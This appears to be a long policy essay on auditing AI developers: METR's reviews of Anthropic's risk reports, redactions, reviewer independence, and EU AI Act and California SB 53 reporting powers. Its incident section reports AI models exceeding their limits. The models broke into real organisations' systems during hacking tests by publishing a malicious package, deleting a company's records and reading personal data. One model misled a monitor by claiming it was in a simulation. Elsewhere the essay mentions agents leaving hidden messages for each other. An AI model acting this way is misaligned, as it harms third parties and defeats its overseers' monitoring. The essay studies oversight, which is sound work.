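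Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and each audit to lapse when those conditions change. The full report would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, but the public might get a redacted version. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and would benefit if demand for audits grew. The paper proposes a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which would help protect against bad auditors.

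### What METR saw and how much it could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times, with different kinds of access. The first reviews covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model might secretly undermine its work. In October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed a second sabotage report (METR, 2026).

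METR then widened its scope with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November it published two documents on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the matter directly, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed what the company had written about it.

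| Review (2026) | What METR saw | How publication worked |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage | The unredacted report, with five passages missing from the public version; a draft of an internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | METR also judged Anthropic's redactions of its own report, including whether the stated reasons were sound |
| May: automated research | Material from the March review and further non-public material | METR published its original review and one updated for Anthropic's planned corrections |
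| Frontier Risk Report: AI agents at four companies | Internal models, including their chain of thought, and other non-public evidence | Each company decided what non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control |
| October: misalignment | Only the internal version of the August Risk Report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, and did neither |
| November: automated research | A private version of the August Risk Report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether the findings depended on it |

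None of these reviews checked whether a company had followed its procedures. METR was assessing arguments about danger, so its findings show how access affects an outside reviewer's opinion, but not how often a company broke its rules.

The May review concerned Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. The report relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal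 before automating it completely.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would have missed this criticism. METR published both its original review and an updated one, which lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong the first time, and it recommends reading the original.

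METR's Frontier Risk Report looked at whether AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm or start operating outside the company's control. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, describes six main findings about the agents' means, motive and opportunity. METR also wrote a private report for each company. This division is useful because executives can get details about their own company's weaknesses that they would never let competitors read, while the public report can compare companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

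The October review is the clearest evidence that redactions can mislead. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. The best guess of the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

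Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those examples, since a description of how monitoring failed could help someone evade it. But the redactions would have left even a careful reader of every published page too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing that until METR spoke up.

In November METR had far more access, but Anthropic also redacted much more of its report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

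That leaves the public with the opinion of a reviewer who saw a great deal of evidence. The evidence could support several answers, and the public can't examine most of it. METR did what it could by listing which important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. A review of this kind is much more useful to readers who can see the unredacted version, such as directors.

METR has also tested controls by trying to defeat them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Noncompliance records would not have included these weaknesses, because the companies didn't know about them.

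### The incident Anthropic found while preparing files for METR

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems in three separate incidents during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model has to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic describes what happened:

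- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties, and stopped after recognising that they were real.

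Anthropic found these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed the models could have reached the internet. It relied on this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

In August, staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently, when they found a set that the search had missed. These transcripts were also from tests with internet access. When staff scanned them, they found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

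*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete its task. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. It then reached a machine outside the test, took administrator-level control with a password it found there, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its allotted amount of text.

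The request for transcripts therefore led staff to discover, before METR's investigation began, that their own search had been incomplete. To hand over all the raw records, they had to work out what the complete set was. A request for a summary of the three known incidents would probably not have had this effect. This is only one case, but the same should be true of noncompliance records. A company that must produce every entry on late evaluations has to look in places it could skip if it were only describing the ones it remembered.

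Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had a Claude model review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The total had risen from three incidents to four, and the "four evaluations" in press reports of the larger search were these same incidents.

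The closer look also changed Anthropic's explanation, so anyone who had received only the July summary would have been left with a more reassuring one. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

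Nobody noticed the January incident for seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated tools to check only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since added a filter that stops a test and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

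AI reviewers can be misled by the transcripts they review. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. The search of 481 million transcripts did find that incident, so the two tools do not share every fault. Still, METR would be wise to choose some transcripts itself rather than rely only on those Claude flagged.

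Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, although Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

Outsiders can sometimes find deviations without any internal access, though most deviations leave no public trace. In September, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left around 18,000 messages for one another on a little-known German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. The messages were public, so nobody needed OpenAI's permission to read them.

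### Claude as a reviewer of Anthropic

Claude Mythos 5 could search Anthropic's internal files when it reviewed the August Risk Report, so it had much better access to raw material than METR had for its October review of the same section. It also had an obvious conflict of interest.

A human reviewer's conflicts of interest are easier to understand than a model's. Someone who owns shares in a company has a known reason to be lenient, and selling the shares removes it, but nobody can be sure which way training has biased a model. If Mythos 5 did have hidden objectives, it would have had a reason to call the report reassuring, so readers could not have relied on a favourable review when they most needed an accurate one. Anthropic also built the model, chose the question and decided what to publish.

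For these reasons, the review's praise deserves less weight than its criticisms. One criticism was that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident entirely; "the public record is poorer for its absence", according to the review as quoted by The Next Web. According to thezvi, the review also shared a concern that Anthropic might be training its models to do well on the tests it uses to check them.

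METR's human reviewers, who work for another organisation, independently reached a similar view of the redactions two months later. This agreement makes both reviews more credible on this point, even though each had a serious limitation. Claude was not independent, though it had the records, and METR's more independent reviewers had only the report in October.

The best argument for also using a model is speed. Claude finished its review in 24 minutes, so a company could run one on every quarterly summary that goes to its board. An internal auditor could choose the question, use a model from a different developer, and check a sample of the records behind each criticism. The auditor would still have to decide what counted as an omission.

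### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A company that dislikes a reviewer's findings can usually choose a different reviewer next time. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can reject outside reviewers of Risk Reports, which limits management's choice somewhat. Anthropic has also said that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

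A developer that chooses its reviewers can also leave one out. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Muncaster. News of Anthropic's agreement with METR came a day later. A month earlier, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute, and the company may have had an ordinary reason. But when access is voluntary, outsiders can't easily rule out that a reviewer lost access for finding something embarrassing.

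METR is less financially dependent on the companies it reviews than a typical auditor is. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it should be able to survive losing any one company's cooperation. But AI companies give it free access to models and tokens (the units in which they sell model use) for its research, and withdrawing that access could hurt METR more than withholding a fee.

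SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and employs people who are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that many of these relationships would count as conflicts of interest under the rules for financial auditors.

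Embedded evaluators have less authority than the bank supervisors Amodei compared them to. Regulators place those supervisors inside banks, and a bank can't remove them, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, which can then do little except tell people.

The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to settle. METR has published unwelcome findings, including a statement that one of Anthropic's arguments did not support its conclusion. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in the May, October and November reviews, perhaps because the ratings were right. Nobody yet knows how METR would act if it thought a risk was high and Anthropic wanted to go ahead anyway.

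Having several reviewers would help. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has been in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second reviewer check the first one's work, but only if the company gave both the same records.

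Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections. Auditors would disclose all their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop around for lenient ones, and wait before moving between auditing a company and working for it. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to find ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. Internal auditors have a similar problem because the company pays their salaries, so their independence depends heavily on whether the board or the chief executive decides on their raises and dismissals.

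### Confidentiality and reports to regulators

A reviewer who reads raw logs takes on the duty to protect them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Letting reviewers read noncompliance records on the developer's own equipment reduces the risk of a breach and protects employees whose complaints appear in the records.

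However, strict secrecy makes a reviewer's work harder to check. If only three people at METR may read an investigation file, their colleagues can't easily correct any misunderstandings.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the terms announced in October 2026. It can still require redactions. METR's right to state its conclusions publicly does not by itself allow it to give a regulator the records behind them.

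Suppose a METR employee at Anthropic finds an investigation file showing that managers falsified the date of a safety test. METR could publish its opinion that the company had not followed its framework, but Anthropic could redact the details. California's attorney general would need those details to prove a violation. If METR's contract treated regulators like any other outsider, METR could not hand over the file without Anthropic's consent. In the passage SE Gyges quotes, Amodei lists "report incidents" among the embedded evaluators' tasks but does not specify to whom.

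SB 53 protects only a developer's own employees. A METR employee who took the file to the attorney general would therefore probably have no protection under the act, and Anthropic could respond by ending the arrangement.

METR already deals with public authorities in other ways. It gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and belongs to a California task force on cybersecurity. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September on the Hugging Face break-in and industry-wide patterns. A reviewer can describe such patterns without revealing any one company's files. But METR's rules should prevent the researchers who have read Anthropic's most sensitive records from sharing them with colleagues who advise regulators.

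Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors in an audit before it is final, then sending the full version to regulators in some cases. A contract could define those cases in advance, such as falsified test results or a serious deviation that the board had known about for 30 days without acting. The reviewer would then not have to choose between keeping quiet and losing access, and the company would know which records might reach a regulator before granting access.

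## What the EU AI Office can expect and demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, has been able to demand information from AI developers and fine them if they refuse. The office therefore does not have to wait for a reviewer such as METR to share documents. But officials need to know what to ask for, and the documents that developers send without being asked seldom mention deviations.

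The AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns those duties into detailed commitments for companies that choose to sign it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

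### What signatories send unprompted

A signatory must give the office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. The same deadline applies to updates, which must include a note of what changed and why. If a company relaxes a testing deadline that its staff kept missing, the office will see the new deadline and the stated reason, but not necessarily how often staff missed the old one.

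That information belongs in a framework assessment, which signatories must carry out at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the framework or their adherence to it. The assessment must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the previous one, and a plan to fix the problem if it could recur. There is no minimum severity, so the assessment should include even a test that finished three days late.

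The framework assessment is the closest thing in the Code to a summary of noncompliance records, but the Code does not require companies to send it to the AI Office. The duty to notify covers only the framework and its updates. The assessment also concerns only the framework a company adopted under the Code, so a breach of only OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework might not appear in it.

Signatories must also send a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, although the office can allow up to 15 more business days if they send an interim version. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it tested the model, and what its safeguards can and cannot do. Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires it, so the office should see much more than the public. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models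 every six months, and whenever they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include in its Model Report at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and it must supply more if the office asks. If one transcript in twenty showed that a test had malfunctioned, five random transcripts would have only about a 23% chance of including one of them. The samples also don't show whether staff ran the test on time or had permission to skip part of it.

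Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers to report them "without undue delay", and the Code sets a limit for each type of harm. The time runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
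| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must file a report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must include the root cause, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as figures on near misses (when a serious incident could have happened but did not). Those figures could show a trend in lapses, but the office would receive them only after a serious incident.

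It is not always clear which incidents count as serious. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives companies some leeway. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not cover the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

OpenAI's reporting deadline in the Hugging Face break-in depended on whether an earlier event counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken control of one of the company's own servers. If that was a serious breach, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face. If not, the five-day reporting period probably began on 20 July, when OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, and the company could lawfully announce the incident on 21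 July before reporting it to the office. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### Deviations that no report has to mention

Most deviations harm nobody and leave the framework unchanged, so they can fall below every one of these triggers. The table shows what the office would receive about five kinds of case that have come up earlier:

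| Deviation | What the office receives unprompted |
|---|---|
| A safety test finishes late and the model passes | The result, in the Model Report, but not necessarily the missed deadline |
| Colleagues use a new model before a required test | Nothing about the missed step, unless a serious incident follows |
| An executive approves an exception | Nothing, unless the company also changes its framework |
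| The company rejects an employee's complaint | Nothing |
| A filter fails on some platforms for months, with no known harm | An updated Model Report, if the company thinks the gap materially undermined its case for accepting the risk |

The last row leaves the company a lot of discretion. When Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had not covered its contractor platforms, it raised its risk rating only from "very low" to "low". A company in that position could argue that the risk was still acceptable and wait for the next scheduled update.

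If these events breached the company's framework, most of them should appear in its next framework assessment. The rejected complaint wouldn't, because a company that believes it followed its rules won't list a breach. The office would need the complaint itself to check whether the company was right.

Deviations involving unreleased models are even harder for the office to see. Companies must give it a Model Report only when they put a model on the market, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Code also commits signatories to managing risks during development, but where the two texts define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails. A developer could therefore dispute whether the Act covers a deviation that happened entirely during internal testing.

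### What the office can demand

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission get around most of these gaps. The Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted and set a deadline.

This wording appears broad enough to include raw noncompliance records. A signatory uses its adherence to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Code commits it to carrying out its own framework, so records of its failures to do so are relevant. Officials could first ask every signatory for its latest framework assessment, which each should already have or be preparing, and then for the original entries behind particular cases.

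A company also has to be more careful with a summary for the Commission than with one for its board. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". If a company described 12 serious deviations but carelessly left out four more that it had graded as minor, it could be fined for the omission even if none of the deviations was itself an offence.

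Article 101 sets the maximum fine for every offence at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. This includes failing to supply information or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for that offence.

To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the Act itself, whereas under SB 53 a deviation from the company's framework can be enough. A skipped test might infringe Article 55, which requires proper evaluation of the model, but a test that was three days late probably would not. When it sets a fine, the Commission must also take account of the company's commitments under the Code.

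*Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model if the company's information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate severe risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. Officials or independent experts can request access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and this access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to stop logging their activity, so the company can't see which tests they run.

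This access covers the model but not the company's files about its staff. An evaluation would not reveal that an executive had approved twelve exceptions, but it could uncover deviations that nobody had recorded. For example, officials with access to the hosting systems could test the filters on every platform and find a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

If officials find a serious problem, the Commission can require a provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Christoph, it can also make a company's promises to deal with a severe risk legally binding. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

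Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

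### Records that companies must keep

The AI Office can obtain a record only if the provider has kept it. *Article 53* requires providers to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how they trained and tested a model, and to give it to the office on request. The Code also requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and documentation on serious incidents for at least five years.

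Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their management of severe risks so that they can prove they followed the Code. These would presumably include an executive's decision to waive a biological-weapons test, but might not include an engineer's message about forgetting one. The Code sets no separate retention period for these decisions, and it lets companies wait until the office asks before compiling the information.

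That is convenient for companies, but a file they compile in response to a request is a summary, with the same weaknesses as any other. Officials who want the original entries should ask for them explicitly, and for the dates when staff created and edited them.

The Code does not expressly require a log of deviations, but without one, a company would struggle to list every instance of non-adherence once a year. Samwald and colleagues similarly argue for tracking information before a serious incident happens, because by the time a company learns of the incident, the relevant evidence may be scattered or overwritten.

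### Trade secrets and the people who report

Developers may be reluctant to hand over raw logs that contain trade secrets. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect such secrets, including source code. But officials are evidently meant to receive them under the Act, because Article 55 sets out how officials must treat trade secrets they obtain. Secrecy is therefore not a reason for a company to refuse to provide a record.

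A company can still dispute how much data the office needs. Article 78 limits authorities to data that is "strictly necessary" (text reproduced by activeMind.legal). Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises this standard as undefined and too demanding, and warns that companies can obstruct regulators merely by claiming that information is confidential. The Commission's July 2026 rules partly address such obstruction. Officials can require a company to justify its claim for each document and, if it does not, treat the contents as not confidential.

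Those rules govern what the Commission may disclose but don't settle how much it may request. A request for every entry about biological testing over six months is easier to justify than one for the entire log.

Employees who supply documents also risk being identified during the procedure. After the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file, though they may not share it with their client. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm to whoever submitted it. The rules don't mention whistleblowers, so officials should remove identifying details from a complaint before passing it on.

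Under Article 78, the Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A record that a US developer sends to the Commission could therefore reach a US regulator, but only under such an agreement.

### Companies that did not sign

A provider that stays outside the Code must still obey the Act. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" and report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Code's reporting deadlines of two to 15 days don't bind it. It also doesn't have to carry out a framework assessment, so there may be no list of deviations for the AI Office to ask for.

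The Commission has indicated that it will trust signatories of the Code more, and that it will send other providers more requests for information and require more detail from them, as Christoph explains. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent company outside the Code. If officials asked such a company about deviations from its own safety rules, it might reply that the rules were voluntary. That answer would be weak if the company had presented those rules as its alternative means of compliance.

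### What the Code requires inside the company

The Code also tries to make sure that someone in the company sees the problems that the office does not. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring severe risks, and for providing assurance that the process is adequate. A company is presumed to comply if it adopts a particular structure:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the work.
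- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, who does not run research or products, monitors how well they do it.
- A chief audit executive or equivalent, with an internal audit function and outside help where appropriate, reports to the board or another independent body.

Companies can choose a different structure if it suits them, but the Code still goes further than most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. It also requires management to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get suitable resources, including "access to information and knowledge". An auditor who could not open the noncompliance records would have a good argument that the company had not met this requirement.

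The Code is less firm about protecting staff who report. It requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples. In one, staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. This fits the evidence from whistleblowing hotlines that heavy use of a channel can be a good sign. Other examples are anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and annual reminders of the whistleblower policy.

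Another example of good culture is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks, if they acquired it through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it. That wording covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. But an example of good culture protects people less than a right to sue would, and people in Europe would rely mainly on the EU's separate whistleblower law.

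### How the office has used its powers

The EU AI Office started with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials question providers about how they assess and reduce risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says that the office will continue and perhaps intensify them. The Commission intends to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

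Dialogue can be faster than written requests. An engineer can explain in ten minutes why a test was late, while a written answer might go through several lawyers first. But the public does not learn what officials asked or whether a company changed anything as a result. Voluntary cooperation can also be slow. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

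The office has opened a channel for information that companies do not volunteer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool that lets people working with AI providers securely report possible violations. The phrase "working with" seems broad enough to include contractors and outside evaluators, so a METR employee who found a falsified test date might be able to report it. The tool would not by itself release that employee from a confidentiality agreement. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel.

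The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Earlier that summer, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

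Accounts differ on which companies had to answer which questions. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on reporting by Euractiv, describes two sets of requests, one about copyright to more than 30 companies and one about safety and security to selected developers of the most advanced models. If Nemko Digital's account is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have had to explain their safety practices.

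The security questions reportedly covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A company that had ignored an evaluator's recommendation might have to disclose that. But there is no public sign that the office asked for framework assessments or internal records of noncompliance.

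Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that some developers did not receive the requests because the office was already in close dialogue with them. That explanation makes sense if those developers had answered the same questions, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. The Commission did not name the recipients. When asked about the summer's incidents, the Commission's spokesman said only that it took them very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

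The requests are a preliminary step that can lead to a formal investigation. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described the matter as a test to come. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or any other outcome by early December.

Three months is not long for a case of this kind. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Political pressure could slow enforcement further. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

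### Whether the office could read raw logs

The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

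The unit's 36 staff could read every noncompliance record if each developer made a few hundred a year, but not if each made tens of thousands. Suppose ten developers each make 200 records a year and an official needs 20 minutes for each record. Reading all 2,000 would take about 670 hours, or roughly four months for one person. If automated monitoring increased the total to 20,000 records per developer, reading them would take about 67,000 hours, a year's work for around 40 people. That would leave nobody in the unit to read Model Reports, investigate serious incidents or test models.

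Understanding an entry also takes longer than reading it. Officials who read that a team "used an alternative evaluation" would need to know what the original test measured and whether the substitute was adequate. They would probably have to ask the developer, and 2,000 such conversations a year would be too many.

It would be better for the office to request each signatory's framework assessment every year, along with a list describing each noncompliance record from the same period in one line. Officials could then choose which original records to read, some at random and others for a specific reason, such as the same type of test having failed at another company. The Code already does something similar for evaluations, giving the office a description, a few random samples and the right to ask for more.

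The office has an advantage over any board or auditor because it can compare companies. If four developers each skipped the same kind of test after a minor model update, each might treat it as an isolated mistake, but an official who saw all four cases could tell that the industry had a problem with how it defines "minor". This would work only if companies recorded deviations in a similar way. The Commission has already published a standard form for serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, and could publish one for framework assessments.

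Officials would still depend on the company to produce a complete list, because none of the powers in Articles 91 to 93 lets them enter its offices and search its files. The threat of a fine for an incomplete answer helps only if someone can discover what is missing. An employee who knows that a record has disappeared could report it through the whistleblower tool, and officials could then request it by date and subject.

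## US state agencies, federal agencies and Congress

No US agency has the European Commission's broad power to demand records from any large AI developer. California receives reports on a few extreme kinds of incident, and other officials have to use older laws or ask developers to share records voluntarily. Officials tried most of these options, with mixed results, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

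### What SB 53 sends to California

A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify the appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, for example, rather than OES.

Under California law, an incident report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include logs or an investigation file. Members of the public can file reports too, so Hugging Face could have reported the July break-in itself. OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

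The largest developers must also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They can cover unreleased models, which the EU AI Office may struggle to see. However, they concern risk rather than compliance, so a developer could write an accurate summary without mentioning that staff had skipped a required test.

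SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement, including in a summary, about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company told the state that it had finished every required test, a noncompliance record showing that it had skipped one could prove the statement false.

Employees can report to the attorney general. They might attach an original record, so this is the route most likely to bring one to the state without the state asking for it. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed SB 53's own whistleblower protection. Employees it doesn't cover have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

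Federal trade-secret law protects a wider group of people, including contractors, from trade-secret claims if they confidentially give information to a state or federal official solely to report a suspected violation of law. An outside evaluator could use that defence, but the developer could still end the evaluator's access.

California's public records law exempts incident reports, risk summaries and whistleblower reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for submitting incident reports and risk summaries confidentially. The state may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

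The public will get only anonymised, aggregated information. From 1 January 2027, OES must publish an annual report of this kind on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. So few companies are large enough to be covered that even modest detail could identify one. OES could also truthfully report no critical safety incidents for 2026, because the legal definition is so narrow.

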